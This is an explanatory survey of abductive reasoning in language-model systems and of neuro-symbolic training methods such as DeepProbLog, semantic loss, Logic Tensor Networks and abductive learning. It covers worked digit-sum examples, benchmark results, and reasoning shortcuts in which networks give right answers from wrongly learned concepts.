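A clinical researcher judged that Graph of States gave the exact diagnosis in 39.9% of 138 published medical cases, compared with 26.1% for the best of eight other ways of organizing the same model. With a language model as judge, Graph of States found the exact cause of 70.7% of 150 computer failures at Lenovo, compared with 34.0%. On the computer failures, the share of answers that were at least relevant barely differed (88.0% and 86.7%), so almost all of the gain there came from making roughly right answers precise.

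The graph's contribution to the gain is harder to determine. Without the graph, the rate of exact medical diagnoses, as graded by the language model, fell from 31.9% to 12.3%. That is well below the 21.0% that a single agent achieved with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so removing the graph seems to have broken the rest of the system as well.

The graph makes the answers easier to audit. Graph of States may record only evidence that a tool has returned, and none of its failures involved invented evidence, compared with 22% of the other methods' failures. An auditor can also see which finding supported which hypothesis. However, the language model estimates the confidence scores itself, so the fixed rules act on numbers that have no derivation. The system also chose an unhelpful test or tool in 56% of its failures.

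### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, changed the model itself. For each training problem, the model writes four answers with its reasoning, and each receives a reward of

R = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3.

Correctness is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. For coverage, a second language model lists the details in the observations and calculates what share the reasoning accounts for. It also scores direction, giving 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and then justifies it, and 0.5 if it is mixed. Training then makes the answers that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

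A correct answer scores (1 + 0.67 + 1) / 3 = 0.89 if its reasoning starts from the evidence and covers two of three details, but 0.33 if it starts from an assumed explanation and covers none.

In one ART story, for example, Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling. A model trained only for correctness selected the explanation that he had seen a shooting star reflected in the water and wished on it. The CEDAR-GRPO model selected the accepted explanation, that he had made a wish with a penny.

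CEDAR-GRPO raised scores by an average of 7.4 points across four small models and 11 tasks that were not in the training data, only 2.7 points more than training for correctness alone. The largest gain was on murder mysteries, where one model went from 26.4% to 57.2%, but training for correctness alone brought it to 56.4%.

Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points from training on both stages of abduction, compared with 5.4 from generation tasks alone and 4.5 from selection tasks alone. The training also improved results on tasks chosen because they were not abductive, so some of the gain probably comes from better general reasoning.

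The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. Coverage rose from 33.1% to 52.9% in one model, but a language model's judgments were used for both the reward and the later measurement, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be circular. On AbductionBench, the direction score was nearly the same for correct and incorrect answers (0.70 and 0.69), which is a further reason to doubt it. Coverage separated them better (0.72 and 0.61). Still, Qwen3-4B scored almost two points lower when trained without the direction reward, so the reward does seem to help, even if the direction score is a poor guide to which answers are right.

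### Is it fair to accept only one explanation?

On ART, the average AbductionBench score falls from 84.5% when models choose an explanation to 38.2% when they write one. Much of this drop may come from the marking, which compares the written explanation with a reference. In one story, a couple spends the evening on the couch after a day off, and the reference explanation is that they went cycling. Painting the spare room would explain the evening equally well, but it wouldn't match the reference. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a language model instead compared GPT-5.4's explanations for ART stories with human-written ones, and it preferred GPT-5.4's 71% of the time, though the two tests evaluated different models.

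Measuring similarity to a reference text can be even more misleading. On UNcommonsense, a dataset of unlikely events, Salimi and colleagues found that the small model Qwen2.5 3B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on one similarity measure. But the judge preferred GPT-5.4's explanations to those of crowd workers 84% of the time, and preferred Qwen's to the crowd workers' only 16.5% of the time.

In ProofWriter, the model supplies a missing fact that would make a conclusion follow from some rules, and several facts may work. GPT-5.4 gave the expected answer in only 21.5% of cases. Because the task is formal, a program could score answers better by adding each proposed fact to the rules and checking that the conclusion follows without a contradiction, which is the logical definition of an explanation. Testing whether a model also finds the other possibilities requires something like HypoSpace's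 recovery score.

A single accepted answer makes more sense in diagnosis, because the patient has a particular disease even if others would also explain the symptoms. But the case must contain enough evidence to identify the disease, and the accepted answer must be right. Luo and colleagues removed 12 of their 150 medical cases for failing one of these conditions. In one, a man in his nineties had abdominal pain spreading to his back, and scans showed a large aneurysm in his abdominal aorta. Graph of States gave the aneurysm as the cause, but the accepted answer was an oddity in his pacemaker's electrical trace, which could not have caused the pain.

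The marking can be unreliable even when the accepted answer is right. In a test by the same researchers, a language model marked ten diagnoses five times each on a scale from 0 to 2, and it gave four of them inconsistent marks. One received 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0.

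## Training a neural network with a set of rules

A neural network usually learns to read digits from thousands of images that people have labelled. If rules connect the digits to something that is easier to record, the network can learn from that instead. In the field's standard test, each training example consists of two unlabelled handwritten digits and their sum, and the rule base contains only arithmetic. Learning is difficult because a sum rarely determines the digits. A sum of 0 has one possible ordered pair, a sum of 3 has four, and a sum of 9 has ten.

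Suppose the images show a 1 and a 2, so the label is 3. A half-trained network gives these probabilities:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image (really a 1) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Second image (really a 2) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The network's best guess for the 1 is a 7. The training method has to correct this error using only the fact that the digits add up to 3.

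### Adding up the possible pairs

DeepProbLog does this with probabilities. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-line program for the task. One line declares that a network supplies the probability of each digit for an image. The other is the rule that images X and Y have the sum Z if X shows N₁, Y shows N₂ and Z = N₁ + N₂.

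Let pᵢ be the probability that the first image shows i, and qⱼ the probability that the second shows j. The probability of the sum n is the total over all pairs that produce it:

P(sum = n) = Σ pᵢqⱼ, over all i and j with i + j = n.

For a sum of 3, the pairs are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), so

P = (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.22.

DeepProbLog finds the relevant pairs by backward chaining from the question. It then compiles them into an arithmetic circuit, a graph in which every "and" is a multiplication and every "or" is an addition. Adding is correct only when the alternatives exclude each other, so the compilation step rearranges the formula until they do.

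Training minimises the loss L = −ln P, which is 1.51 here and would be 0 if the network were certain of a correct pair. Because the circuit consists of sums and products, the program can differentiate it. For a weight θ in the network, the part of the error signal that comes through the first image is

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂P) × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ) × (∂pᵢ/∂θ).

The first factor is −1/0.22. The second, ∂P/∂pᵢ, is the probability that the second image shows the digit needed to complete the sum. It is 0.6 for a 1, which needs a 2, and zero for a 7, because no digit added to 7 makes 3. The third factor is computed as in ordinary network training.

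The network's last layer converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Working through the derivatives gives a simple result. Training pushes each digit's score by the digit's probability given the sum, minus its current probability:

| First image | Current probability | Probability given a sum of 3 | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
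| 1 | 0.30 | 0.82 | **+0.52** |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0 | **−0.40** |

One example with no digit labels has thus moved the network strongly from 7 towards 1.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that learned to output the sum directly:

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
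| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit numbers | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |

The rules help most when data are scarce, because DeepProbLog's network has to learn only ten digits, while the ordinary network has to learn a hundred combinations of digits. With 300 examples, though, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied greatly from run to run. A network trained on one-digit sums also scored 93.4% on two-digit sums without further training, since only the rules had to change. When the researchers replaced 60% of the sums used as labels with random numbers, DeepProbLog still scored 92.9%, compared with 52.7% for the ordinary network.

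### Semantic loss

Semantic loss applies the same idea to any rule about a network's outputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define it for a rule α and output probabilities p as

L(α, p) ∝ −log Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pᵢ).

The sum runs over every true/false assignment that satisfies α. In each term, the first product covers the outputs assigned true, and the second covers those assigned false. The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that randomly drawn outputs obey the rule. If each image has a single output that takes one of ten values, the loss for the digit sum is again −ln 0.22.

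A rule can help train a network even when it doesn't determine the answer. Xu and colleagues used the rule that exactly one of ten outputs is true. They added the rule's semantic loss to the usual loss, which let the network learn from unlabelled images as well. With only 100 labelled digits, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. But a simpler penalty that only discouraged uncertain outputs reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from making the network's predictions more confident. The simpler penalty has no obvious equivalent for complicated rules, such as a requirement that the outputs form a path through a grid.

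Xu and colleagues also proved that, up to a constant factor, semantic loss is the only function that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. As a result, logically equivalent ways of writing a rule always produce the same loss, so an engineer can rewrite a rule for clarity without changing what the network learns.

### Why exact probabilities are expensive

At most ten pairs of one-digit numbers have the same sum, but two two-digit numbers can add up to 86 in 87 ways, and as many as 10,000 pairs of four-digit numbers can have the same sum. A program can avoid going through all these pairs by adding column by column, which only requires keeping track of the carry. The multi-digit program in *DeepProbLog* (2018) instead builds each whole number before adding.

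Many rule bases have no such shortcut. Finding the total probability of all the assignments that satisfy a set of rules is called weighted model counting, and it is #P-hard. A method that did this quickly for every set of rules could also quickly count the solutions of any logical puzzle, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Compiling the rules into a circuit doesn't remove the difficulty, because the circuit can become enormous.

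A program can reuse a circuit after compiling it. One-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. In Manhaeve and colleagues' tests, finding the relevant rules and compiling them took 0.01 seconds for a one-digit sum and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game. Evaluating the network and the finished circuit took 0.002 seconds for the sum and 0.05 seconds for the poker game.

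Other systems approximate; Scallop, for example, can keep only the k most probable proofs. With k = 1, it would use 0.18 of the 0.22 in the example, and with k = 2, 0.20. In Sinha, Premsri and colleagues' *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2026), training on one-digit sums took DeepProbLog 5.8 milliseconds per example and Scallop 6.5. When the question was whether a picture showed a red shape above a blue circle, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds and Scallop 13. But if the correct pair isn't among the k that Scallop keeps, that training example gives the pair no support.

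### Replacing probabilities with degrees of truth

Logic Tensor Networks, which Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, introduced, avoid weighted model counting by using fuzzy logic. Every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1, and simple formulas combine the values. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, a later paper with the same main title, extend the version based on products:

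- a and b = a × b
- a or b = a + b − ab
- not a = 1 − a

For the digit sum, the rule is that the two images show, in order, one of the pairs of digits that add up to 3. The four pairs have the truth values 0.02, 0.18, 0.01 and 0.01. Joining them with "or" gives 0.212, slightly less than the true probability of 0.22, because the "or" formula subtracts the chance that two pairs are both right, which is impossible here.

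Other errors are larger. If "the first image shows a 1" has the value 0.3, then "it shows a 1 and it shows a 1" has the value 0.09 instead of 0.3, and "it shows a 1 or it doesn't" has the value 0.79 instead of 1. This happens because the formulas use only the values of the parts, not how the parts are related. The result therefore depends on how the rule is written. Xu and colleagues noticed this when they tried to build a fuzzy version of their own loss for comparison.

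"There exists" brings a further distortion. Logic Tensor Networks often replace a long chain of "or"s with a generalised mean of the n truth values,

((a₁ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where p is a number that the engineer chooses. Suppose p = 2 and the network is completely certain of the correct digits. The rule's truth value is then 1 for a sum of 0, which has one possible pair, but only 0.5 for a sum of 3 and 0.32 for a sum of 9. A low value may mean that the network is wrong, or just that the sum has many pairs. A larger p reduces the problem, giving 0.79 for a sum of 3 when p = 6.

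The choice of formulas can stop the network from learning. Łukasiewicz logic, another common kind of fuzzy logic, defines "a and b" as a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. All four pairs in the example then have the value 0, and small changes to the network leave them at 0, so there is no error signal. The product version can produce error signals that are too weak or too strong, and Badreddine and colleagues add techniques to limit this.

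Despite these distortions, a network can learn well from fuzzy rules, because training only needs a signal in roughly the right direction, and making the correct pair more probable raises the rule's truth value. The language also handles general rules that have exceptions, such as "if x is a friend of y, then y is a friend of x". But an auditor shouldn't read a truth value of 0.5 as a 50% chance that the rule holds.

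Fuzzy logic avoids the compilation step but still has to handle the large number of combinations. For sums of two-digit numbers, the rule in *logLTN* (2023) covers every choice of four digits that gives the right total.

### Guessing, checking and revising

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks turn the rules into a differentiable formula. Abductive learning instead keeps the rules as an ordinary logic program and uses it to correct the network's predictions. In *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018) modelled the method on Charles Bowditch's decipherment of Mayan numbers. Bowditch read one hieroglyph as a 9, found that this made the dates on the tablet inconsistent, and tried numbers with similar hieroglyphs until the dates were consistent.

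One round with the example goes as follows:

1. The network outputs its most probable digits, 7 and 2.
2. The rule base derives a sum of 9, which contradicts the label, 3.
3. Abduction lists the pairs that would explain the label: (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0).
4. The program selects one of them. The smallest revision is (1, 2), which changes only the first digit, while the others change both. It is also the likeliest, with a probability of 0.18.
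5. The network trains on the images as if a person had labelled them 1 and 2.

The labels in the last step are pseudo-labels because the system inferred them. The program treats the selected pair as certain, so the push towards 1 for the first image is now 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, compared with 0.52 in DeepProbLog.

This certainty is harmful when the selection is wrong. Suppose the network had instead given the first image a probability of 0.5 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 1, and the second image 0.6 for a 2 and 0.3 for a 0. Its guess, 3 and 2, adds up to 5 instead of 3. Two revisions correct the sum by changing a single digit: (1, 2), with a probability of 0.06, and (3, 0), with a probability of 0.15. The program selects (3, 0), and the network trains on a 1 labelled as a 3 and a 2 labelled as a 0, although it had guessed the 2 correctly. DeepProbLog would also give the wrong pair more weight, but it would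 leave 29% on the right one. In both methods, the network depends on other examples to correct the mistake.

A variant called A³BL weights every possible revision by its probability instead of choosing one. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) shows that training on these weighted labels follows the gradient of semantic loss. In the example, the push towards 1 is again 0.52. Abductive learning therefore differs from the probabilistic methods mainly in whether the system chooses a single explanation.

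Committing to one set of pseudo-labels helps an auditor. A log of them would record that the program relabelled a particular image from 7 to 1 because the sum was 3, and anyone could check a sample of the entries against the images.

### Cost, accuracy and what people have to supply

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Abductive Learning*, compared several of the methods on a harder version of the task. Photographs took the place of digits, so that pictures of one kind of object stood for 0, pictures of another kind for 1, and so on. The table gives the share of images that each network recognised and its training time in minutes:

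| Method | One-digit numbers | Two-digit numbers | Four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 8%, 270 min | Over 12 hours | Over 12 hours |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 68%, 30 min | 71%, 56 min | 71%, 473 min |
| Abductive learning | 70%, **13 min** | 74%, 27 min | 73%, 254 min |
| A³BL | **72%**, 21 min | 76%, 29 min | 73%, 291 min |
| Curriculum Abductive Learning | **72%**, 16 min | **77%**, **22 min** | **76%**, **133 min** |

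DeepProbLog's 8% accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes. The probability formula can't be the cause, because A³BL has nearly the same error signal and reached 72%. The training settings are a likelier cause. The times are better evidence, since they fit the amount of computation that exact inference is known to need. The table doesn't establish a general ranking, because the other accuracies are fairly close together and Hu and colleagues were testing their own method.

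The methods also differ in the knowledge they require. DeepProbLog needs a logic program that derives the label from the network's outputs. Semantic loss needs only a constraint, which may do little to narrow down any particular answer. Logic Tensor Networks need formulas and a choice of fuzzy operators, which affects the result. Abductive learning can use any reasoning program that can detect a contradiction and fill in missing values, even if the program isn't differentiable.

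Training can also start with an incomplete rule base. Dai and colleagues trained their system on images of binary equations that people had marked only as correct or incorrect. The rule base described how an equation is laid out and how to calculate bit by bit, but not the results of adding particular bits, so the system had to learn the symbols and the addition rules together. Because its early guesses were almost random, it began with easy examples and moved to harder ones.

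### Trying fewer revisions

Abductive learning is slow when the program has to check many possible revisions against the rule base. It can save time by identifying which symbols are probably wrong, blanking those out and querying the rule base for replacements. But if it misidentifies the errors, it has to query again, and earlier systems often needed hundreds of queries for each training step.

Probabilistic Symbol Perception, from Jia, Han and colleagues' *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (2025), trains a second network to estimate the probability that each symbol is wrong. The program then tries the possible combinations of errors, starting with the most probable. If the estimates for three symbols are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, it first tries the case where only the third is wrong (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432), then the case where none is (0.288), then the case where the second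 and third both are (0.108). Jia and colleagues found a way to generate the most probable cases directly, which avoids listing and sorting every case, a task whose running time grows exponentially with the number of symbols. Whenever a query succeeds, the second network learns from the result.

With only five queries per training step, the method reached 96.7% accuracy on equations made from digit images. It led the runner-up by a wide margin, but the exact gap is unclear because the table of results has inconsistent figures for the runner-up, with 88.3% at the end of training but 72.7% at its best. On two other sets of equations, the method reached 71.5% and 72.0%, in each case less than three points above the best alternative.

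Curriculum Abductive Learning shrinks the list of revisions by introducing the rules in stages. For addition, it might start with the rules for 0 and 1 and then add those for 2 and 3. It moves on once the network recognises each current symbol better than chance, so at each stage most of the uncertainty concerns the new symbols. Under simplifying assumptions, Hu and colleagues proved that the number of training steps needed grows no faster than the square of the number of possible revisions. The benefit is largest when the labels contain little information. In a chess task where the label indicated only whether any piece attacked another, the staged method raised accuracy from 73.8% to 86.8%.

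The early stages need examples that contain only the symbols introduced so far, and the label doesn't always show which examples those are. A sum of 1 can only come from a 0 and a 1, but a sum of 6 could come from two 3s or from a 0 and a 6. In many applications, someone would have to identify the suitable examples.

### Court sentences and household chores

Hu and colleagues also tried the staged method on 687 criminal judgments from a 2020 study of theft sentencing. A language model identifies factors in each judgment, such as voluntary surrender or a previous offence. The rule base then calculates a sentence from those factors. If the calculated sentence differs from the one the court imposed, the system uses abduction to look for a revised set of factors that would explain the court's sentence, and the model trains on the revised factors.

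Before this loop began, the model trained on either 10% or 50% of the data. In the 50% condition, ordinary abductive learning reached an F1 score of 0.910, a measure that combines precision and recall. Introducing the rules in stages raised it to 0.920, reduced the average error in the sentence by about 7% and cut the amount of text needed for training by a third. In the 10% condition, the average error did not change. The gains in the 50% condition are small, and the differences in F1 are about as large as the variation between runs. The study shows that the loop can work on real documents. But a matching sentence is weak evidence that the model identified the right factors, because different sets of factors can lead to the same sentence and judges have discretion that no rule captures.

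In Shao, Hao and colleagues' *Learning for Long-Horizon Planning via Neuro-Symbolic Abductive Imitation* (2024), the rules concern the order of events. A robot learns a chore, such as cleaning a car with a rag and then putting the rag in a bucket, from demonstrations whose individual moments are unlabeled. The system assumes that the demonstrator completed both steps in that order. It then looks for the division of the recording that satisfies this order and best fits the network's current outputs, and uses the result as pseudo-labels for training.

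### Which explanation the network settles on

Gao and Jiang studied what determines which set of labels a network learns when several sets satisfy all the rules. In one experiment, they divided 24 photographs of birds and cats into groups of four and gave the network only the number of cats in each group. There were 9,216 sets of labels that fit the counts. They trained 96 models, varying the starting point and the method of converting errors into updates. All 96 satisfied every count, but 93 mislabelled at least one photograph. From the same starting point, different update methods always led to different sets of labels.

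Gao and Jiang also proved that a network's choice of labels can become permanent. Their result depends on the probability that the labels satisfy all the rules at once, which is the same quantity that semantic loss uses. Once this probability exceeds one half, further training on the same data cannot change any label, provided that the updates are small enough and any two sets of labels that satisfy the rules differ in at least two places.

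The digit sum shows why. Two different pairs of digits with the same sum differ in both digits. To switch the first image from a 3 to a 1, training must pass through a point where the two are equally likely. At that point, whatever the second digit is, at most one of the two gives the right sum, so the probability of a correct sum is at most one half. But each update raises that probability, so a network already above one half can't reach that point. The proof assumes that only the network's last layer learns and that every update uses all the data. In the bird and cat experiment, Gao and Jiang changed the update method after the models had passed one half, and none of the 288 continued runs changed a label.

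Even when the rules allow only one answer, the network may not learn the right labels. Suppose the training images are all 0s and 1s. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals both digits in a pair, but a sum of 1 doesn't show which image is which. If the network starts out tending to mistake each digit for the other, every pair with a sum of 1 reinforces the mistake, and only the other pairs correct it. Gao and Jiang tested this with birds and cats in place of the digits. When the ambiguous pairs had 90% of the weight in training, all 96 runs found the right labels. At 98%, 25 of the 96 runs swapped every label.

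Standard training methods also produce different labels from the same counts. Gao and Jiang trained whole networks on 1,024 photographs with two common algorithms, SGD and Adam, using the same starting networks and counts for both. In the 28 cases where both resulting networks satisfied every count, they labelled a median of 90 photographs differently. For each additional percentage point of training photographs that a network mislabelled, its accuracy on new photographs fell about one point further behind that of a network trained on the true labels.

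## When a trained system gives right answers from wrong concepts

Most of the networks in the bird and cat experiment matched every count but mislabelled at least one photograph. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a network learns a mapping from images to concepts that satisfies the rules and gives right answers, but some of the concepts have the wrong meaning.

### Two concepts that the rules treat alike

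Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the example of a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network reports which of the two it finds in a camera image, and a rule turns the report into "stop" or "go". The training data contain only the right action for each image. Suppose the network learns the two concepts the wrong way round:

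| In the image | Correct report | Swapped report | Action in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Stop |

The table covers every possible situation, so even unlimited training data would contain no image on which the swapped network chooses the wrong action.

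Suppose an engineer installs the same network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. On an emergency call, the ambulance approaches a green light with a pedestrian on the road. The network classifies the scene as a red light with no pedestrian, and the rules correctly derive "go" from that classification.

### When the answers determine the concepts

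Let g be the concepts that are really in an image, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β(g) the answer that the rules derive from g. The network gets every training answer right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The correct mapping, α(g) = g, always meets this condition. If it is the only learnable mapping that does, the answers determine the concepts. A network could also hedge between several mappings, but *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) proves that ruling out every definite wrong mapping also rules out the hedged ones. For fixed rules, the proof assumes that each image has definite concepts, that these concepts determine the answer, and that hedging between concepts with different answers makes the system less sure of its answer.

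Marconato and colleagues worked out how many mappings meet the condition when the training data cover every combination of concepts and the network can learn any mapping. If n combinations lead to the same answer, the network can output any of the n for each of them, which gives nⁿ possibilities. The total is the product of these possibilities over all the answers. In the car example, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are wrong. Most of the wrong ones map different combinations to the same one instead of swapping them. For example, one outputs a red light and nothing else whenever the car should stop.

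The total grows very quickly. It is more than 10⁷⁸ for a network that reads both digits of a sum at once, and a formula from Marconato and colleagues gives about 10⁹⁰³ for a real driving dataset with 21 concepts. These figures measure how little the answers constrain the concepts. A shortcut is much less likely than they might suggest, because a network would find most of these mappings very hard to learn.

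Restricting the network can remove the ambiguity. If one network reads each digit separately, as in DeepProbLog's addition program, it has to give every image of a 4 the same label. Two 4s add up to 8, so that label must be 4, and the same argument determines the label of every other digit.

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, turned this argument into a general test. They assume that the network already groups images by concept and only has to name the groups. Training then amounts to a puzzle in which the names must agree with all the answers, and the task is learnable if and only if the puzzle has one solution. When it does, the concept error is at most ε once the number of examples exceeds

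(1/κ) × ln(B/ε),

where B is the number of possible combinations and κ is the probability of the rarest one. For sums of two digits, with all 100 pairs equally common, an error of 1% requires about 920 examples. This is optimistic because grouping the images is much of the work, and DeepProbLog needed far more examples in practice.

If the puzzle has several solutions, more data will not show which is right. He and Li proved that the average concept error is then at most d/L, where L is the number of concepts and d is the number whose names differ between solutions. For example, if the label is the remainder when the sum is divided by 9, the network can swap the digits 0 and 9 without changing any answer, so d/L = 2/10.

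*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out that testing every two-way swap does not establish that there is only one solution. For example, a network might learn the hand signs of rock-paper-scissors only from who won each round. Swapping any two signs would reverse the result between them. But if the network takes rock for paper, paper for scissors and scissors for rock, every result stays the same.

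Training can fail to find a solution even when only one exists. In some of Gao and Jiang's runs, for example, the networks swapped every bird and cat. Their errors on the unambiguous pairs were a sign of trouble, but such pairs were rare, and an engineer might have dismissed the errors as noise.

### Scoring answers and concepts separately

Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks for shortcuts. They trained networks on every possible pair of digits, with both digits read at once, and kept 30 runs per method that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut. No runs learned one when the network read each digit separately.

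Reading each digit separately was not enough when the training data left out most pairs. In a second test, the training sums were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 for even digits, and 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9 for odd ones. A network can misread every digit as the one five places away (0 as 5, 5 as 0, 1 as 6, and so on) and still get all eight sums right. It would then answer 11 for 0 + 1.

The third test used BDD-OIA, a set of frames from real driving videos, with 16,000 for training. The system has to choose among four actions, and people have annotated the frames with 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "road clear". The table gives F1 scores in percent:

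| Task | Method | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight digit sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Eight digit sums | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Eight digit sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog, trained with concept labels as well | 68.2 | 60.5 |

On the digit sums, two of the methods got nearly every answer right while recognising almost no digits. The driving result is harder to interpret, because a network trained only on the concept labels scored just 60.3 on concepts, so some of the shortfall from 100 must come from concepts that are hard to see or badly annotated. A better measure of the harm done by shortcuts is the 21 points that DeepProbLog's concept score rose when it was given concept labels. The same labels lowered its action score by three points, so an engineer who compared only action scores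 would have chosen the version with the worse concepts.

### What the remedies cost

Applying the counting argument to the car shows how far several remedies narrow the choice:

| Remedy | Mappings left, including the correct one |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Label the concepts in images with only a pedestrian | 9 |
| Require the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts | 6 |
| Train on the ambulance's emergency rule as well | 4 |
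| Label the pedestrian images and require reconstruction | 2 |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but people have to supply them, in the worst case for every combination of concepts. Even when a few labels are enough in theory, they can fail in practice. In the test with eight sums, labelling the 4s and 9s leaves only the correct mapping. Yet with those labels alone, the concept score stayed below 1 for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks and reached only 21.5 for semantic loss. When Marconato and colleagues added a penalty that encouraged the networks to use all the digits equally often, the scores rose to 88.0 for DeepProbLog, 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks and 41.5 for semantic loss.

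*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes to reduce the labelling. People label a few examples of each concept, and the network classifies a new image by its similarity to them. This works if the images of each concept form a distinct cluster. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), Marconato, Morettin and colleagues report that neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels have removed every shortcut from BDD-OIA.

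Training a network on several tasks together requires answers for each task but no concept labels. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). With only the sums as labels, concept scores were about zero. With only the products, they were between 38 and 78, partly because 0 × 2 is 0 whatever value the network assigns to the 2. With both as labels, all three methods tested scored above 98.

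The tasks have to complement each other, though. He and Li combined two tasks in which the label was the remainder of a digit sum. Remainders after division by 2 and by 3 give the remainder after division by 6, so the network still can't distinguish 0 from 6, 1 from 7, 2 from 8 or 3 from 9. Remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine all ten digits, although neither task alone determines any digit.

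Reconstruction needs no extra labels. A second network is trained to redraw the image from the reported concepts and some information about style, which it can't do if the first network has merged a 3 and a 5. Reconstruction doesn't prevent swaps, because the second network can learn that "5" means a picture of a 0. On the eight sums, reconstruction alone left the concept scores near zero and lowered DeepProbLog's score on answers from 85.1 to 79.8. It is also impractical for street scenes, which are much harder to redraw than digits.

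An expert can sometimes add a rule instead. If the car's rules stated that a light is never red and green at once, the network with swapped concepts would violate that rule whenever a pedestrian crossed at a green light. Adding a rule takes little work when a suitable one exists, but the rules of arithmetic can't be changed to make digits easier to learn.

The way the rules connect to the network may matter too. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encoded rules and constraints in a single matrix and found that such design choices strongly affect how well a system avoids shortcuts. These choices can't remove ambiguity from the answers, so they presumably help by steering training towards the right mapping. The problem gets harder when a system has to learn its rules as well as its concepts. In simulations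 of that case, *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* found that contrastive learning was the only remedy that helped, and only partly. Contrastive learning trains a network to report the same concepts for altered copies of an image and different ones for different images.

When none of these remedies is enough, the system can at least indicate which concepts are doubtful. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, to get the answers right using concepts that differ as much as possible from one network to another. In the driving example, some networks might detect a pedestrian where others detect a red light, while all detect green lights in the same images. Averaging their outputs gives a probability of about 50% for the doubtful concepts and near 100% for the green light.

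A single network usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it gives each concept an independent probability. Suppose the task is to decide whether two binary digits differ, and the possible readings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the network gives each digit a 50% chance of being 1, it also puts 25% on (0, 0) and 25% on (1, 1), which lead to the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes it toward one reading. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this with one network that fills in the concepts step by step. According to Marconato and colleagues' 2025 overview, it matches or beats bears on how well confidence reflects accuracy.

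The ensemble doesn't correct any concepts, and it takes several times as much computation to train as one network. Its main practical use may be to reduce the number of labels needed, since people can start by labeling the images on which its networks disagree most.

### Auditing the first line

When the swapped car stops for a pedestrian at a green light, its trace is "there is a red light, so stop". The trace is complete and its step is valid, but the premise that there is a red light is false. The trace is also faithful, because the report of a red light did produce the decision. The debugging procedure for rule bases would trace a wrong answer back to such a premise. Here the car was right to stop, so an auditor has no reason to start that procedure.

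The auditor has to compare the reported concepts with the images, and the choice of images matters. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights will look correct on images that show both or neither. A network that reports a red light whenever it should stop will look correct on every image that shows only a red light. A good sample therefore includes every combination of concepts that leads to the same answer, even combinations that are rare on the road.

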